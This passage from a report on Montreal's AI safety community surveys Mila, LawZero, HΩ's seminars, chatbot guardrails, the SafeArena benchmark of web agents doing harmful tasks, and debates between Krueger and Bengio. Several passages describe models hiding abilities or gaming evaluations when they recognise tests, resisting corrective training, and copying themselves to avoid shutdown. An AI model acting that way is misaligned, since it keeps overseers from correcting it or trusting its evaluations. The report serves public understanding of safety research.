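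Few of these people came to Montreal as safety researchers. Courville was already teaching when Krueger was a student. Maharaj, who worked with Krueger on hidden incentives while at Mila, is now a professor at the business school HEC Montréal. Much of the growth has come from established professors taking up safety, many of them supported by general AI funding. CIFAR renewed Gidel's chair in October 2025, in the same round as Krueger's appointment, and announced renewals for Sridhar and Khomh in May 2026 (CIFAR, 2026). It also supports a safety project of Gidel's that studies how well language models' safeguards hold up against deliberate attack.

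IVADO has also funded chairs in AI ethics and governance. HEC Montréal's *IVADO announces the creation of six new research chairs in artificial intelligence* lists Joé Martineau's chair in organisational ethics and AI governance, which dates from December 2024, and Warut Khern-am-nuai's chair in economics and ethics at McGill. Both chairs focus on helping businesses and governments adopt AI responsibly, which is a different problem from keeping control of it.

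### Testing web agents

Reddy, a McGill professor who works on language, has become one of the more visible faculty members working on safety. In *Ensuring the future of safe AI* (2025), IVADO thanks him, Bengio and Umesh Vazirani for leading a workshop in Berkeley on language models with safety guarantees. IVADO followed the workshop that autumn with a semester of events on autonomous agents and their risks.

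His group's *SafeArena* (2025), by Ada Tur, Nicholas Meade and others, measures whether web agents will carry out harmful tasks. A web agent can create the accounts and publish the posts for a harassment campaign, whereas a chatbot can only write the text. The team therefore tested agents' actions on working copies of four kinds of website, including a discussion forum and an online shop. They wrote 250 harmful tasks, covering misinformation, illegal activity, harassment, cybercrime and social bias, and 250 harmless ones.

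The harmless tasks help distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task, which is a sign of safety, from one that tries it but gets lost on the website. An agent that completes harmless tasks but not harmful ones is probably refusing. The researchers also graded each attempt on a four-level scale, from immediate refusal to full completion of the harmful task.

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful requests, and Qwen-2, from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 27.3%. Both companies had trained their models to refuse such requests in conversation, but the training did not carry over reliably to acting on websites. Some of the requests GPT-4o did not complete were failed attempts rather than refusals. The models date from 2024, and today's agents are far more competent, so they are less likely to fail at a harmful task for reasons such as not finding the right button.

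### The AI Safety Studio

On 10 October 2025, Mila announced its AI Safety Studio, a team led by Simona Gandrabur that builds safety tools for others to use (Mila, 2025). Its first project was on chatbots and young people in distress. The studio planned to develop guardrails and tests that follow a conversation over many turns, and to research how to align language models with human values. Mila attributes the funding to the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", presumably the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI).

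This harm is already happening. University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* cites the case of Adam Raine, an American teenager whose family sued OpenAI after his suicide, alleging that long conversations with its chatbot had deepened his distress. The Studio is also working on the problem of chatbots encouraging users' delusions, according to BetaKit's *Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*.

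In March 2026 Mila held a week-long national hackathon with the telecoms company Bell, the computing provider BUZZ HPC and Kids Help Phone, a Canadian crisis service for young people. Mila's *Building Safer AI for Youth Mental Health* reports 333 participants in 80 teams. Their task was to find and fix weaknesses in a chatbot that Kids Help Phone is developing. One team used a language model to simulate young users, which produced realistic test conversations without exposing anyone's private messages.

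Another team, Liminal, was not among the three winners but published its findings in *Guardrail Design for the Kids Help Phone Virtual Assistant*. Liminal reports that the assistant gave no safety assessment in response to "je veux mourir" ("I want to die"), answered French messages only in English, and told victims of abuse to talk to an adult at home. It also reports that the assistant caught 9.5% of crises and that 28.6% of its alarms were correct. Catching 2 of 21 crises while raising 7 alarms would give the same percentages, so the test may have been very small. The examples are more informative than the percentages, particularly the advice to abuse victims, which sounds caring but could send a child back to the abuser.

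On 9 July 2026, Mila released the Studio's first public tool, Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail, with ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source tools for online safety (Mila, 2026). The tool is a classifier based on BERT, a type of language model small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor. It estimates whether a chatbot's response encourages suicide or gives instructions for it, and the developer's software can then block the response. Developers can lower the classifier's threshold to catch more dangerous responses, but this also stops more harmless ones.

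The developers trained the classifier on synthetic examples generated with a language model and tested it on 1,200 more that they had held back. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of dangerous responses that the classifier catches. On a smaller set of indirect and coded cases that people wrote, recall was about 0.89, so the classifier missed roughly one dangerous response in nine.

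The second figure is the better guide to how the classifier would perform in use. The 1,200 synthetic examples came from the same process as the training data, so the score on them mostly shows that the classifier learned that process. ROOST and Mila say they still need to make sure it works on real chatbot output. They found that it caught more suicide assistance than general-purpose safety filters, which is the main argument for having a specialised one.

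A more basic limit is that the classifier evaluates one response at a time, without the user's messages. The family in the Raine case blames the cumulative effect of long conversations, and each message in such a conversation could pass the filter. At the Studio's launch, Mila promised to direct users to help, but the tool does not yet do this. Mila and ROOST plan versions that cover whole conversations, user messages and more languages.

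### Stopping AI or building it safely

By the time the Studio released its classifier, Krueger had taken leave from the university for 2026 to run Evitable, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He founded it in 2025 to make the public aware of the dangers of AI and help communities resist its development. Evitable sums up its message as "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice", and spreads it mainly through media appearances and partnerships with civic groups. An early fundraising appeal described Evitable as self-funded, with $40,000 tentatively promised by private donors.

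In making his case for stopping, Krueger told the parliamentary committee that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. He also said that neither interpretability nor alignment is adequate for superintelligence, and that no amount of investment is likely to change that in the foreseeable future. His own group's research gives some support to his view of interpretability. One of its studies, on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand, found parts that matched recognisable features of the input but did not necessarily play any causal role in what the model did.

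He also argued that keeping control of the machines would not be enough. He expects companies and governments to replace people with AI if it is cheaper and faster, until political decisions happen too quickly for humans to take part. An aligned AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still contribute to this.

Krueger answered the objection that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't by saying that governments could get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Very few companies can produce such chips, so governments would have only a few places to control. He called this one simple option and allowed that there may be cheaper ones. In *AI is not inevitable*, the essay in which he announced Evitable, he wrote that the barriers are political, not technical, and admitted that there is no guarantee of overcoming them. Those political barriers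 are most of the difficulty, because the small number of factories makes a ban easier to enforce once governments have agreed to it but does little to make them agree.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Krueger welcomed the call but told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *‘State of emergency’*, that it did not go far enough. He wanted "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development". Evaluators with full access would still depend on tests, he said, and a capable enough model can recognise a test and behave well or hide its abilities. He thought that humanity would more likely than not lose control to AI permanently within five years unless it changed course. A rogue system can still be unplugged today, but if one copied itself onto many computers, nobody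 would be sure which to shut down.

Many of Krueger's Montreal colleagues work on the assumption that safer systems are possible. IVADO's programme aims to develop agents that are "safe and reliable", and LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, has the most ambitious plan. Its proposed Scientist AI would have no goals, and so no reason to fool a test. Krueger's opening statement to Parliament did not discuss such a design. His objection to testing applies less to Scientist AI, because LawZero bases its argument on how the system is trained, not on how it behaves in tests. But LawZero has yet to show that the argument holds in practice, and if Krueger's five-year estimate is right, the system might arrive too late.

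The two camps agree more about what to do now. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, describes an open letter in which Bengio asked employees of the leading AI companies to consider leaving. Scott presents the letter as part of an effort to slow the release of unsafe models and allow time for safe designs and regulation. So Bengio also thinks the current pace is too fast for his own approach to succeed. He and Krueger disagree about what the extra time could achieve. If Bengio is right, a pause could end once researchers had a design they could trust. Krueger doesn't expect such a design in the foreseeable future, so he wants an indefinite moratorium.

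Even if Scientist AI worked, it wouldn't prevent another company from building something more dangerous. As a guardrail, it would help only if somebody made companies use it, and that would take much of the political agreement that Krueger is trying to bring about.

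## Reading groups, meetups and ties to the wider field, 2018 to 2026

Outside the professors' labs, the easiest way into AI safety in Montreal is a public meetup that has had several hosts. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a nonprofit that writes about AI's effects on society, used to hold events there. The meetup later joined AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a national network. Horizon Omega (HΩ), the nonprofit that Orpheus Lummis founded some time after the 2018 unconference, now runs it in partnership with that network. Horizon Omega counts 72 past events. It prioritizes risks that are large, neglected and tractable, the criteria effective altruists use to choose among causes, but its topics also include privacy, dignity and fairness.

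Turnout has varied a lot. Two people came to a 2025 meeting where the group discussed a chapter on the malicious use of AI, according to *International AI Safety Report*, a calendar entry by Montréal AI safety, ethics, and governance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has continued separately, and in October 2026 it published issue 201 of its newsletter, on oversight, sovereignty and surveillance.

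### Student reading groups

Students have had their own groups. AI Alignment McGill, a club at McGill University, holds reading groups during the semester and organises hackathons. Krueger once ran a safety reading group at Mila. Tamara Paris of McGill and Veronica Xia of Mila organise Mila's AI Governance Reading Group, which meets every two weeks and alternates between discussing a paper and hearing a speaker. The topic for 5 February 2026 was what AI companies should have to disclose so that the law can hold them accountable. The reading was *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper on New York City's law about automated hiring tools.

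A third group began in March 2024 as Against Military AI, the first at Mila to discuss the use of AI in war. Its organisers say it faced more challenges than other reading groups, without specifying them. Many people still came, and in December 2024 the organisers held a workshop on the harms of military AI with speakers from abroad. They took the interest as a sign that much of Mila wanted to understand the social consequences of its work. On 17 April 2025 they widened the subject to science, technology and society in general and renamed the group Critical Science (2025).

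It is unclear which of the three were still meeting in late 2026. The governance group's schedule stops in February 2026, Critical Science announced its new name in 2025, and the McGill club's page on the Alignment Forum lists no events. Student groups often neglect their web pages, so these groups may well have continued. The firmest evidence of regular reading sessions after spring 2026 comes from HΩ.

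### HΩ and its seminars

HΩ became much busier in the second half of 2025. In July it opened a website listing the city's safety organisations and events, and in September it started a new series of talks on safety, ethics and governance. By the end of the year its volunteers had run 18 talks or workshops and a hackathon, with 218 registered participants, according to Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review*. That is about 11 per event, if the total counts every sign-up. The speakers were mostly local, from Mila and McGill.

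HΩ's other series, the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, has a wider reach. Its talks cover the kind of mathematical assurance that LawZero also seeks. The six talks in 2025 drew 249 sign-ups in total, and the speakers included researchers from Singapore, Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley.

In one talk, Agustín Martinez Suñé of Oxford spoke about making language-model agents safer with PDDL, a formal language for specifying possible actions and their effects. Ordinary software can check a plan written in PDDL before an agent carries it out. In another, Benjamin Plaut of Berkeley spoke about learning when mistakes are irreversible. A standard reinforcement learning agent learns which actions are dangerous by trying them, which doesn't work if the first mistake can't be undone, so Plaut's approach lets the agent ask for help.

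HΩ also works with people who doubt that such assurances can achieve much. In June 2025 it facilitated the Limits to Control workshop in Louisville, Kentucky, where participants approved a public statement that reliable control of AI eventually becomes impossible in principle as systems approach full autonomy. This view is partly compatible with the seminars, because a proof that a coding assistant will not delete files could be sound even if nobody could prove anything comparable about a fully autonomous system.

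### Ω Labs and the comparison with Toronto

On 1 May 2026, HΩ opened Ω Labs, a shared workspace on Saint-Denis Street. It has room for 8 to 10 people to work and for 20 at an event, according to *Ω Labs is open in Montréal* (Orpheus Lummis, 2026). Membership fees and donations pay for it, and the members run it through monthly meetings. Lummis hopes it will become the default place for people in the field to find one another.

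AI Safety Papers We Love, a reading group, meets in the space every two weeks. Someone presents a paper for 25 minutes, everyone discusses it for 45, and people then pitch papers for later sessions. Fourteen people came to the first session, which had about ten places, according to Montréal AI safety, ethics, and governance's *AI Safety Papers We Love #1*. They discussed *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and others. The paper sorts the failures of interacting AI agents, which may occur even when each agent is safe on its own, into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but get in each other's way, conflict when their goals differ, and collude when they cooperate but people need them not to.

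Another session, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, was based on an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and covered whether effective altruism's criteria justify ranking AI safety so highly.

Toronto has a larger workspace with steadier funding. Trajectory Labs, a nonprofit downtown, has operated since 1 January 2025 with money from Open Philanthropy. When it was announced, more than 30 people had free, 24-hour access to its office, with two community lunches a week. Many were independent researchers or worked remotely for nonprofits elsewhere. The sizes aren't quite comparable, because Trajectory Labs counts members and Ω Labs counts places. In Montreal, Open Philanthropy's large safety grants went to Mila, and at the end of 2025 HΩ had secured money for the next year's seminars but not for its other projects.

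Lack of money is a bigger problem for a small volunteer group than lack of space. HΩ said it would spend donations on organisers' time, venues and food, and that it wanted to start paying its staff.

### A community or just a shared city?

In 2026 HΩ invited people to discuss whether Montreal's organisations work as a community or are "just co-located". The invitation, *Quel rôle pour Montréal en sûreté de l'IA?* (Montréal AI safety, ethics, and governance), listed Mila, LawZero, IVADO, CAISI and HΩ itself. It also listed OBVIA, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, and PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Seventeen people came. After a short survey of who does what, they split into groups to discuss what was missing, who should talk to whom, and what to do in the following months.

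The organisers' event page doesn't give their answers. Horizon Omega (HΩ) has at least dealt with the lack of a single place to find out what was going on. Its *Introducing the Montréal AI safety, ethics, governance newsletter* announced a monthly bulletin in French and English covering events, jobs and other opportunities, policy and research.

The organisations have people in common. Several LawZero researchers also belong to Mila, and Mila researchers speak at HΩ's events. But a turnout of 17 is small for a city where IVADO's safety programme alone involves about a dozen professors. "Community" seems a fair word for the few dozen people who keep meeting each other, but too strong for all the institutions on the list.

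### International and federal work

Some of the same people help to write the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international review of the subject. The report summarises the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI for governments, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio chairs the project. Shalaleh Rismani of Mila was one of four core writers, and Sören Mindermann, also of Mila, was scientific adviser to the chair while the team planned the report. The secretariat has five people at Mila and nine at the UK AI Security Institute. The informal reviewers included Siva Reddy, who works on web agents at McGill, and Tamara Paris of the governance reading group.

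The report makes no policy recommendations, but one of its findings supports Krueger's objection to relying on tests. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

CAISI has become an important source of money for safety research in Canada. According to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), the federal government gave CIFAR $27 million to run an independent research programme. Catherine Régis, a health law professor at Université de Montréal who holds a chair at Mila, directs it with Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto. In 2025 the programme spent $2.4 million on 12 projects, including Mila's AI Safety Studio. CKOM reported that another project, led by Bengio, looks for the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions.

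The first call for proposals typically offered a modest $100,000 for up to a year, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Régis conceded that there was no easy answer to the gap between public funding for AI safety and company spending on AI development, but she argued that public research was still necessary because the gap would otherwise keep growing. CAISI has no power to regulate, so its influence depends on whether policymakers and companies use the research.

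The programme extends well beyond Montreal. In February 2026 CIFAR added four alignment projects, each funded with $165,000 for a year, as part of an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. Two are at the University of Toronto and two at the University of Alberta (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). At Alberta, Bei Jiang will try to estimate the probability of failures so rare that they would never appear in ordinary testing, and Linglong Kong will study whether further training can reliably correct a model that resists it.

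Mila has its own links with industry. It scheduled a meeting for 10 November 2026 at which a group of academics and companies, which Mila calls a community of practice, would discuss how to develop, govern and deploy AI agents. The stated aim was systems that are secure and reliable as well as high-performing.

### Where former students went

Alan Chan has stayed closest to the Montreal groups. Nicolas Le Roux and Krueger supervised his PhD at Mila, according to his page on the website of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors. He is now a senior research fellow at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies how to govern AI. He was due to return to Mila's governance reading group as a speaker in February 2026. He was also another informal reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report*.

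Chan mostly studies AI agents. His papers on GovAI's *Alan Chan* page include proposals to give AI systems identifiers and make agents' activities more visible. If an agent places a fraudulent order, for instance, the shop needs a way to find out what placed it and who was responsible. These measures could be used before alignment is solved, and they would help against ordinary fraud as well as against an agent that had escaped control.

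Nitarshan Rajkumar took a master's degree at Université de Montréal and did research at Mila before becoming an adviser to the British technology minister. In that post he co-founded what is now the UK AI Security Institute and helped create the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* profile. He left the civil service in August 2024, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported, and later helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the international report that Bengio now chairs, which gave Mila one of its main roles abroad.

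Others whom Bengio trained went to the companies building the most powerful systems. He addressed his open letter of 8 October 2026 to them and to people who had learned from his work (Bengio, 2026). He says he is not judging those who stay, and acknowledges that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model. He asks his readers to consider honestly whether they want to be part of the race, and urges those who put safety first to leave.

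The people most likely to respond are those who care most about safety, which would leave their employers with people who care less. Whether leaving helps depends on how much influence they had. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described an atmosphere of near resignation, in which people try to make their own work safe while accepting that the race will go on. If that is typical, their departure would do little to weaken safety work there. But this is one person's account, and Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero. He writes that it lacks time and people, and that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

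In the letter, Bengio also settles part of the old argument on the lab's mailing list. He writes that he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened earlier.

### Present harms and extinction

Some people at Mila were unhappy with Bengio's change of mind. When Susan D'Agostino asked him how colleagues had reacted, in a 2023 interview in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he said the most common reaction came from people worried mainly about discrimination and human rights. They feared that discussing risks that sounded like science fiction would distract from injustices already happening. These included the concentration of power and the lack of a voice for minorities and for people in other countries who have to live with the technology.

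This summary of their view comes from Bengio, who disagreed with them, but the reading groups' choices suggest that it was fair. The founders of Against Military AI started it because AI already had a role in war, and the New York law that the governance group studied concerns people applying for jobs now. Neither subject depends on a forecast about superintelligence. Researchers who think such forecasts are unreliable can still see whom today's systems hurt, and can often measure the harm.

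While still at Mila, Chan made the case for worrying about extinction in the Future of Life Institute's *Alan Chan* profile. The case rests on the size of the possible loss. Like Krueger, he expected a more intelligent system with the wrong goals to win out over humans, and he added that even well-aligned systems might cause catastrophe, for example by fighting one another. He thought such AI was likely within the century and possibly within a couple of decades. The argument implies that waiting for evidence about extinction as good as the evidence for present harms would mean waiting too long, though it doesn't make those harms less real.

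Bengio has tried to explain why colleagues who share humanist values disagree so sharply. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he calls for more humility. *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice* covers his view that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one, since good regulation would reduce many kinds of risk. This argument is persuasive for some rules. An outside audit can check for both racial bias and dangerous capabilities, and a limit on corporate power would address a worry both sides share.

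It is less persuasive for budgets and agendas, where people have to choose. In February 2025 Régis and Papernot said that CAISI's programme would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and bias, rather than the longer-term risk of extinction. A year later the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which its first edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, partly because a United Nations panel would consider the broader concerns. Both decisions were defensible, but each set aside one side's concerns. The fear that Mila's researchers expressed in 2023 was reasonable, and people worried about extinction had reason for the same fear.

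The stated remit of CAISI's programme has since become broader, ranging from discrimination and disinformation to the loss of human control. Mila held its first AI policy conference on 15 January 2026, with sessions on protecting young people from chatbots and on governing frontier AI. Mila's published programme lists speakers from both LawZero and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on AI's present harms. LawZero's Damiano Fornasiere and Matt MacDermott have also advised Mila's policy fellows, according to Mila's *AI Policy Fellowship Publications*.

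Cooperation is easiest on problems that matter whichever side is right. The AI Safety Studio's chatbot work addresses one such problem, because a model that becomes less safe over a long conversation is a danger to a distressed teenager today and a bad sign for more powerful systems. Human oversight is another. Rismani and Lummis hosted an HΩ talk, listed on the Montréal AI safety, ethics, and governance calendar, on when a person is actually overseeing an AI system. That question applies both to an official who approves an algorithm's benefit decisions without reading them and to an engineer nominally in charge of a thousand agents.
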